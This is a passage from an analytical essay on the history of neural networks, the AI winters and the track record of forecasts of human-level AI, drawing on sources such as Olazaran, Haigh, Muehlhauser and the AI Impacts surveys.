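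But the decline started too early for the book to have caused all of it. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of their collection of leading AI research because they found the progress "barely discernible". The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966 and turned to robotics. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow, who had developed his own learning rule for single-layer networks, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract bigger grants well before the book appeared. From the 1970 budget onwards, Congress also required the Pentagon to fund only research directly relevant to the military. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

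These dates don't entirely clear Minsky and Papert, because many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Olazaran thinks those arguments had already done damage. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted "some hostility" behind the research and said that he and Minsky objected to money going into what they saw as misleading applications. He also said that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about what perceptrons can do, and that the AI community had wrongly taken the book as proof that all neural networks were bad.

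In a later article Olazaran argues that this reading suited symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, because it helped make that approach look like the only serious one. His school of sociology explains the end of scientific disputes by the allies each side gathers, and he says there was nothing "intrinsically superior" in Minsky and Papert's case. That seems right about their guess on deeper networks, but it is wrong about their theorems, which would hold however many allies Rosenblatt had. The book probably finished off a field that was already losing funding and researchers, and then discouraged others from entering it.

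### Backpropagation

Training a hidden unit requires knowing how much it contributed to the final error. Backpropagation calculates this by working backwards from the output.

Take a network with one input, two hidden units A and B, and one output. The input is 1, and it reaches A with a weight of 0.5 and B with a weight of 1.0. Both hidden units pass positive sums on unchanged, so A gives 0.5 and B gives 1.0. A feeds the output with a weight of 0.4 and B with a weight of −0.2. The output is then

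0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × (−0.2) = 0.

Suppose the wanted output is 1, so the answer is too low by 1. For each weight, the method calculates how fast the output would rise if that weight rose a little. For the weight from A to the output, this is simply A's value, 0.5. For the weight from the input to A, it is the input times the weight further along the path, or 1 × 0.4. Each weight then changes by the error times this effect, times a small step size, here 0.1:

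| Weight | Old value | Effect on output | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B to output | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Input to A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Input to B | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.98 |

The new output is 0.54 × 0.45 + 0.98 × (−0.1) = 0.145, which is closer to 1. The weight from the input to B went down even though the output was too low, because B was pulling the output down. Nobody had to specify target values for A or B to make these changes.

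With more layers, the computer keeps multiplying along each path and reuses the results from layers it has already processed, so one backward pass covers every weight. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes gradually. It doesn't work on the perceptron's all-or-nothing units, because a slight change in a weight usually has no effect but sometimes flips the answer.

Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature* in 1986. A book that Rumelhart and James McClelland edited that year described a network that needed 2,232 training examples to learn XOR, a function with only four possible inputs. Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

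More useful results soon followed. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US zip codes. It misread about 5% of the new digits in their test.

Papert wrote in 1988 that the influential new neural network demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease", since they all ran on small computers. He also warned that they involved toy problems, that no theory showed the networks would keep working at a realistic size, and that networks "scale very badly". If he was right about 1970, slow computers don't explain why the first stall lasted so long.

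### The second stall

LeCun's digit reader took three days to train, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. Larger problems exposed several weaknesses at once.

One reason neural networks stalled was the vanishing gradient problem, which Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed in 1991. At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's response. Most networks then used a smooth S-shaped response whose slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights are about 1, the signal shrinks at least fourfold per layer. After ten layers less than a millionth of it is left, so the early layers barely learn.

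A lack of data was another obstacle. A network with many weights can memorise a small set of examples and then fail on new ones, and in the 1990s large collections of labelled images didn't exist. Computers were also too slow to train big networks in a reasonable time.

Meanwhile, other methods did as well or better with less trouble. The best known was the support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik presented in its standard form in 1995. It finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of examples. This problem has a single best solution, which a computer can find reliably. Backpropagation could reach different solutions depending on its starting weights, and making it work took a lot of skill. Researchers with a few thousand examples had good reason to choose a support vector machine.

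Interest stayed low for years. As late as 2006 Kassan described a typical network as having no more than 64 input units.

### What changed in 2012

By then Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled ImageNet, a huge collection of hand-labelled photographs. Its yearly contest gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network now called AlexNet. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

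AlexNet used backpropagation, and its layout resembled LeCun's network from 1989. It was far bigger, with 60 million weights, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics processors. These chips were designed for video games and can do many simple multiplications at once, which make up most of a neural network's computation. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also changed the units so that they kept positive sums and turned negative ones into zero, like the units in the example above. The slope for a positive sum is 1, so the error signal shrinks much less on its way back. During training, they switched off half the units in some layers at random, which made it harder for the network to memorise the training examples.

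The breakthrough came from more data and faster chips, along with modest design changes. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because Krizhevsky's team introduced them all at once.

Progress in language took a few years longer. The leading translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, so they made poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training sentence together. For each word, the network scores how relevant every other word is, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of what the other words contribute. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, the standard formula gives them shares of about 88% and 12%. In "Anna filled the kettle and switched it on", a trained network can give "kettle" a large share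 when it processes "it". Backpropagation adjusts the weights that produce the scores. Almost all large language models are transformers or close variants.

### Scaling laws

Papert had complained that there was no theory of what would happen to networks at a realistic size. There still isn't much of one, but there are measurements. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that, with enough data, their error followed a simple formula:

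L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode words and their positions. L, the "loss", measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Every tenfold increase in N cuts the loss by about 16%. For example, the formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a billion weights and about 1.99 for 10 billion. This means the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from about 9% to about 14%.

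The formula has since been superseded. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computing power should go toward a bigger model. By their figures, a hundred times the computing power calls for a model about 29 times as large. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that models and their training data should grow at about the same rate, which makes the model only ten times as large and leaves far more computing power for data. They trained a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on much less data.

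Papert was partly right about scaling. Making a model ten times larger to lower its loss by 16% is expensive. But the computation needed didn't grow as quickly as it did for Simon's search programs, and companies could afford it. The formula forecasts only how well a model predicts text, not which abilities appear at which loss or when AGI will arrive.

The next table gives the number of adjustable weights in one well-known network from most decades. The 1970s are missing because few people trained networks then.

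| Year | Network | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | Mark I perceptron | 512 |
| 1987 | NETtalk | About 18,600 |
| 1998 | LeNet-5, a successor to LeCun's digit reader | About 60,000 |
| 2006 | Hinton's deep belief network for digits | About 1.7 million |
| 2012 | AlexNet | About 60 million |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion |

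The count for the Mark I comes from Olazaran. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for any one piece of text because it is divided into many specialised parts, most of which are inactive at any moment. The table includes it because Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the model's size, while OpenAI and Anthropic no longer do so for their leading models.

### A bad design or a slow computer?

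Many of the ideas that made neural networks succeed were old by the time they worked. Backpropagation was nearly forty years old when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, counting from Werbos's thesis. Some of the limits that skeptics pointed to were real, however, so impatience alone doesn't explain their doubts. A perceptron with one adjustable layer, in which each unit takes input from only a limited part of the picture, can't determine whether a figure is connected, however many units it has. Minsky said that Rosenblatt and others in the 1960s "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and he was right to object for machines of that design.

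The mistake was to apply the limits of one design to every neural network. Block pointed this out in 1970, writing that Minsky and Papert had treated as the final structure what Rosenblatt's side had considered "a temporary handhold". But Block had no multilayer perceptron that worked well either. He could only say that such networks had potential, which supporters of any failed research programme could also say.

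A proof had established the limits of single-layer perceptrons, but no proof settled what deeper networks could do, so someone had to build a large one to find out. When Papert warned that networks would scale badly, neither he nor his opponents had enough computing power to run the experiment that would have proved him wrong. OpenAI's later estimate implies that training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A workstation doing a million a second, a reasonable speed for the late 1980s, would have needed about 16,000 years.

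The opposite mistake is to assume that more computing power will fix every failure of a current network. More power would not have helped the perceptron recognize connectedness, and it would not have fixed vanishing gradients without a change in design. In his foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) says that whether the book killed perceptron research is "the wrong question". He would rather know what Minsky and Papert understood to be missing from the networks of the 1960s and the 1980s, and he suspects that recent networks lack it too.

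## Did failed promises of general AI cause the AI winters?

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Popular histories usually list two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. Most of the lost funding had paid for something much narrower than AGI, and some was lost for reasons that had little to do with AI. This differs from the usual story, in which researchers twice promised human-level machines, failed to build them and lost their funders' trust. People who doubt today's forecasts can use that story to count the winters as two more failures of AGI prediction.

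### The translation report

Machine translation was the first field to have its funding cut sharply. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Leon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, said computers might be translating in important subject areas within three to five years. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so they paid for a decade of research.

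The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA then sponsored a scientific panel, known as ALPAC, to check on progress. Muehlhauser quotes the panel's 1966 report, which said there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". The US government stopped paying for translation projects.

Dostert's failed promise was about translation, not AGI, but the two turned out to be closer than he thought. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that a box fits inside a playpen and not a writing pen, but no dictionary or grammar contains that fact. Shannon suspected in 1963 that first-rate translation would need at least some primitive notion of what the words meant.

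### Lighthill, Vietnam and the 1970s

The best evidence that failed promises caused the AI winters comes from Britain, where the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. In his 1973 report, Lighthill criticized the field for its forecasts. Respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring a general-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He checked how earlier predictions had turned out and found the results disappointing. He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, which programs could avoid only by using knowledge that people had supplied about each problem.

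Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and computer models of brain functions but opposed funding for attempts to combine the two into a general science of machine intelligence. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

However, the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the failed forecasts gave the council a good argument for a cut it already wanted to make.

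In the United States, most of the money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which supported a few laboratories without formal competition or specific deliverables. In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon to funding militarily relevant research, and Haigh dates an explicit ban on other work at ARPA to 1973. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research, and they would have worried about this even if Simon and Minsky had never made a prediction. Still, AI laboratories with few practical results were in a weak position once ARPA had to ask for such results.

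The 1970s may not have been a winter at all. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978, while the association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh concludes that the slowdown hit a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the histories. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, quoted by Muehlhauser, called the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Membership figures measure interest rather than money, so they can't settle whether budgets fell, but they are hard to reconcile with a field that had lost its credibility.

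Researchers did lose confidence in quick progress toward AGI. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the methods behind simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems. Muehlhauser found that his sources agreed on this, whatever dates they gave for the winter.

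### How an expert system works

The next boom came from expert systems, which were programs for narrow jobs. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules and tested the rules on cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules that had led to it and went back to the specialist.

Here are two invented rules for checking computer orders:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller board for it, add a controller board.
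2. If the order includes more boards than the cabinet has slots, add a second cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and enough other boards to fill the cabinet, but forgets the controller. At first only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The order now has one board too many for the cabinet, so rule 2 applies and the program adds another cabinet. Nobody wrote a rule connecting disk drives with cabinets. The program can also list the rules it used, so a person can check how it reached the result. But if the second cabinet is too wide for the customer's door, the program will still add it, because neither rule takes the door's width into account.

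John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a much larger system of this kind for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The first release of the system, called R1 and later XCON, had 480 rules, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont estimated that 100 systems saved it $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

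### Japan's Fifth Generation

Governments joined the boom, partly out of fear of Japan. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would run up to a billion logical inferences a second. Its planners wanted these machines to hold conversations, answer questions from large stores of knowledge and translate. One target was a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would get 90% of the work right and leave the rest to people.

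Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested massively. DARPA began its Strategic Computing program in 1983, and American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In Britain, the Alvey program restored the funding lost after Lighthill's report.

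The Fifth Generation project had cost Japan roughly $400 million by 1992. Its researchers built working parallel computers and the software to program them, but not the conversation and translation systems that had attracted so much attention. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted special machines for logic. The Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone who wanted it. The project missed its most ambitious goals, but those goals were for particular abilities, and a machine could have met the translation target and still fallen far short of AGI.

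### Was the 1980s boom about AGI?

Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mainly about expert systems, partly because a search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three individual ones between 1971 and 1992. Those three were based on extrapolating computing power toward the estimated power of the human brain and had little to do with expert systems. *Fortune* wrote in 1984 that the tasks on which expert systems might improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few".

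Evidence on the other side includes a 1982 *Fortune* article that opened by comparing "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether a breakthrough was near. Muehlhauser dismisses this opening as a hook, since the rest of the article described how badly programs coped with even simple tasks. He also warns that the collection of forecasts is probably a biased sample, so the near-absence of AGI predictions in it is weaker evidence than it looks.

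Buyers may also have believed AI could do more than researchers claimed in writing. In 1984 Roger Schank of Yale University described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought these systems already modelled "everything that somebody knows". Schank told him nobody knew how to do that yet, and the developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

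Muehlhauser's conclusion still seems right about the people who made public forecasts and the products that companies bought. The developer's mistake shows how a boom in narrow AI could leave outsiders feeling that someone had promised them an artificial mind.

### The researchers who saw it coming

Schank told that story at a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse when its autonomous vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, the startups would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

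McDermott didn't think it likely, "nor even a milder version of it". DARPA's representative, Ron Ohlander, thought that government funding would probably continue because level-headed people were in charge of it. Schank was more worried. He said big companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied AI, and he predicted that when those groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Pentagon. He also admitted to a failed forecast of his own. Ten years earlier, a colleague had warned him that he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could do what he promised in ten years.

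Much of McDermott's worst case came true. DARPA abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert-system software collapsed around the end of the decade. McDermott and Ohlander had seen the danger but were still too optimistic about funding and sales, as the forecasters of the 1960s had been about machines.

Companies gave up on expert systems mainly because the programs were expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the savings DEC claimed. But few companies had a task as large and repetitive as checking DEC's orders, and AI specialists were scarce and expensive. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also went from bold academic ideas to startups at about that time. Database companies such as Oracle thrived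 because their customers could use the product without hiring a team of specialists to maintain it. On this account, the expert systems industry would have shrunk even if nobody had mentioned human-level machines.

### Cyc, the exception

One large project of the 1980s did aim at general competence. Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, started Cyc at MCC in 1984. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialties because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that people rely on. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to enter that knowledge by hand.

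They began with an encyclopedia article on coke, the fuel. They recorded what the article stated, such as coke's colour and ingredients, and then what its writer expected readers to know already, such as that using a fuel consumes it and that each half of a split lump of coke is still coke. The word "hard" caused trouble because coke is hard compared with other solid fuels but not with diamond, so they had to replace their simple entry for hardness with one that recorded the comparison.

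In autumn 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and his co-authors guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one new concept for every ten articles. They also listed results that would count as failures, which few forecasters in this history did.

Lenat argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a program would improve in kind, not just in degree, once it knew enough. Cyc would then learn from written text, and eventually by running its own experiments. By the late 1980s Cyc had about half a million entries. The team expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and another tenfold increase by the end of 1994, when it would become more efficient, at roughly that point, to let Cyc learn mostly on its own. In their midterm report, *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued that the project might conclude within another five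 years.

The change didn't come, and Lenat (1995) was still describing the project as "now moving toward" its transition. Ramanathan Guha, who co-wrote the midterm report, left the project and later told the journalist Clive Thompson that the team had been killing itself to produce "a pale shadow of what had been promised".

Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, according to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025). That is fewer than the 50 million entries that the team's growth figures implied for 1994, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing. Liu puts the total effort at 2,000 person-years, about what Lenat had originally estimated for an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, so a shortage of labour doesn't explain the failure. Liu estimates the cost at $200 million, while Haigh gives more than $500 million, which may include other MCC work.

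A private company took over Cyc in the mid-1990s and found some uses for it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for studies and explained why it chose them. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. But Lenat was wrong to think that people had to enter common sense by hand before a machine could learn much from text, since language models have picked up a great deal of it from text alone.

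Cyc is a clear example of a failed, dated forecast of something close to AGI. But that failure can't have caused the AI winter of the late 1980s, because the forecast's deadline was still years away when the market collapsed.

### Counting the winters

The AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s add little to the evidence from the 1960s that AGI forecasters err. In the 1970s, Lighthill was reacting to the same generation of promises, and the collapse of the 1980s was mostly the failure of a software business. Cyc does count as another failed forecast, but it was the forecast of one project rather than the view of a whole field.

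The AI winters are better evidence about funding than about whether AGI is achievable. Sponsors can leave quickly for reasons researchers don't control, so a forecast that assumes steadily rising investment should allow for that. A loss of funding can delay AGI without showing that it is impossible or even very distant. LeCun's digit reader dates from 1989, when the expert-system business was collapsing, and much of the work that led to today's neural networks continued through the slump under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

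## Are AI forecasts wrong in a consistent direction?

Simon's twenty-year timeline and Lenat's timetable for Cyc were both much too short. But the two forecasts are remembered partly because they failed, so they can't show which way forecasters usually err. Finding that out requires a collection that also includes forgotten forecasts.

### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter made such a collection for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. They searched online for predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012 and found 257. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with intellectual abilities comparable to a person's. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed those dates in 2012, and Armstrong and colleagues summarised the results in 2014.

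Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone gave a date only for a partly intelligent or a superintelligent machine, he used that date unchanged. This makes some of the years rough. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later edited the collection, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

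The forecast dates varied widely. Even without those after 2100, their standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 26 years. In the 2012 paper, 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. People usually quote this finding as experts always putting it 15 to 25 years away, but almost two thirds of the forecasts fell outside the band. If the forecasts had been spread evenly over the following 75 years, a ten-year band would have held about 13% of them. The forecasts do cluster, but Armstrong and Sotala called this only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

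Their most striking result, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, came from a misread spreadsheet, as AI Impacts explains in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The column they used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. A researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who quoted Minsky, was counted as an expert, and I. J. Good appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about what the data meant. By then the 2014 paper had repeated the claim.

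Armstrong then ran the numbers again with AI Impacts' own sorting of the forecasters:

| Forecasters | Named a date 10 to 25 years ahead | Named a date over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people trying to build AGI twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. This may be because they know more about it, or because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. The samples are also small. For the years since 2000, the edited dataset has 13 forecasts from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

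### Just in time to be saved?

Another popular explanation for optimistic forecasts is that people predict the technology will arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes of MIT. She reportedly found that people who predicted we would upload our minds to computers each expected it at about the time they would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

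Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so most forecasters were not timing their predictions to the end of their own lives.

AI Impacts used another method to test whether people predict that AI will arrive around the year they die. If everyone did, a 30-year-old would put it about 50 years away and a 70-year-old about 10, so the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be close to −1. In the dataset it is −0.017, which is practically zero.

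These tests rule out a strong tendency to pick the last possible moment, but not a milder preference for dates the forecaster will live to see. Kelly's own small search found that many people expected AI within their lifetimes. The original law might still hold for mind uploading, which would more directly save someone from dying.

### Who got into the sample

AI Impacts removed duplicates, forecasts that weren't about general AI, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also removed survey results that the original collection had entered as single predictions, which gave a whole group's answers the same weight as one person's. After a few additions, the collection had 65 forecasts.

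Muehlhauser sorted these 65 by where they came from. Five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together they make up 46 of the 65, or about 71%. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but that would bring the total to 75, so the right number is presumably 19.)

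The people who collected the forecasts also had ties to the people who made them. The searchers worked for MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. MIRI had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew more people in machine learning would have found a different set of forecasts. Forecasts by I. J. Good and by a member of a futurist mailing list in 1998 may both be worth considering, but forecasts by 18 members of the same circle are not independent of one another.

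AI Impacts compared public AI forecasts with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the public forecasts, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The difference was on the order of a decade. People with a surprising view have more reason to announce it, so a list of public forecasts probably makes a profession look more optimistic than it is.

### Why most of these forecasts have no score

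In the edited dataset, the median year by which forecasters thought human-level AI would be more likely than not is 2037, so more than half of the forecasts can't have failed yet.

Forecasts whose dates have passed are a misleading sample of all forecasts. Suppose ten people in 2000 each predicted a different date for AGI, at ten-year intervals from 2010 to 2100. By late 2026, two of them have been wrong, both because they predicted it too early. No prediction can be shown to be too late until AGI exists. If it then arrives in 2055, five of the ten will have been too early and five too late. Someone who judged the group in 2026 would have concluded that forecasters always predict AGI too early.

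A better test is to compare old forecasters with newer ones. The dataset has six forecasts from before 1980, and all six predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole dataset. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. So the pioneers seem to have been unusually optimistic. But forecasters before and after 2000 predicted about the same wait for AI, so the field as a whole didn't simply grow more cautious with experience.

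### What researchers say when asked

Surveys avoid part of the publicity problem because the researchers don't choose whether to raise the subject. AI Impacts has asked authors at leading AI conferences and journals about HLMI four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents, and Portfolio reports the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Median year for HLMI | Years away |
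|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Some accounts give 2060 for the 2022 survey. The forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier in eight years. If researchers had always thought HLMI was the same number of years away, the date would have moved eight years later. In the 1960s, Good's forecast date moved 16 years later in eight years.

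Researchers moved their dates earlier in every new round, which suggests that they kept underestimating progress. But this only compares earlier forecasts with later ones, and the later respondents could be overreacting to impressive language models. The respondents also differed between rounds, and AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023, up from two in 2022. However, the questions were mostly identical, and the shift was large.

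For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading outlets in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It didn't publish the results until September 2026, so even the newest figure describes what researchers thought almost two years ago.

Low response rates matter if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Grace, the head of AI Impacts, summarized the 2023 survey in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One reader objected that only 15% had responded and that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. But the latest survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish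 less in the outlets AI Impacts drew on, and those people may well expect HLMI sooner. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

### Tasks and jobs

The wording of the question makes a bigger difference than any of this. The forecast in the latest round was 2042 when the question was about every task and 2098 when it was about every occupation.

These answers contradict the survey's definitions, under which full automation of jobs should become possible no later than HLMI. Suppose a nurse's job consists of 40 tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all 40, so they can do the job. Slow adoption by employers and laws that protect jobs can't explain the gap, at least for respondents who followed the instructions, because the questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

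We can only guess at the reasons, but a likely one is that people picture different things. "Task" suggests something self-contained, like reading an X-ray or writing a contract, while "occupation" suggests a whole working day, including parts nobody would list, such as noticing that a patient is too frightened to ask a question. The second word may also make people search for the one job that a machine could never do. Some respondents may have thought about real workplaces despite the instructions.

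AI Impacts also asks some people for the year by which a milestone has, say, a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, which suggests that many respondents form their opinions while answering.

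The answers about jobs have also moved closer to the present. *Thousand Authors*, a set of course slides on the survey, gives the median for full automation as 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The gap between the job and task answers has shrunk from more than a century to 56 years, but it is still large. If machines can do everything by 2070, the same profession will have answered too early about tasks and too late about jobs in the same survey.

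### Forecasts that someone has scored

Armstrong and colleagues drew on psychological research to explain why experts might be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. People tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. AGI can arrive only once, and someone who predicts it for 2050 may get no useful feedback for decades. Forecasters can learn much more easily from predictions about next year's machines.

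Some forecasting projects now survey forecasters more often. The Forecasting Research Institute runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. But some of its questions still take a long time to settle. The median panellist expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, and even then people could disagree about whether it is.

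AI Impacts' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, included milestones that are easier to check. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, write a song that people couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work, and independently download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). According to the slides, respondents expected 35 of the survey's 39 tasks to be achievable within ten years.

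A milestone has an even chance of arriving before its median date, so if the forecasts are good, about half of the milestones should arrive early. A single early arrival therefore doesn't show that a forecast was wrong. A consistent bias would show up only if well over half of the milestones came early or well over half came late, and most of the dates haven't passed yet.

A smaller project does have results. The website AI Digest asked people to predict what would happen in AI during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the answers. There were 421 forecasters. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. If enthusiasm for AI leads people to predict too much progress, it should show up in this group:

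| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
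| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

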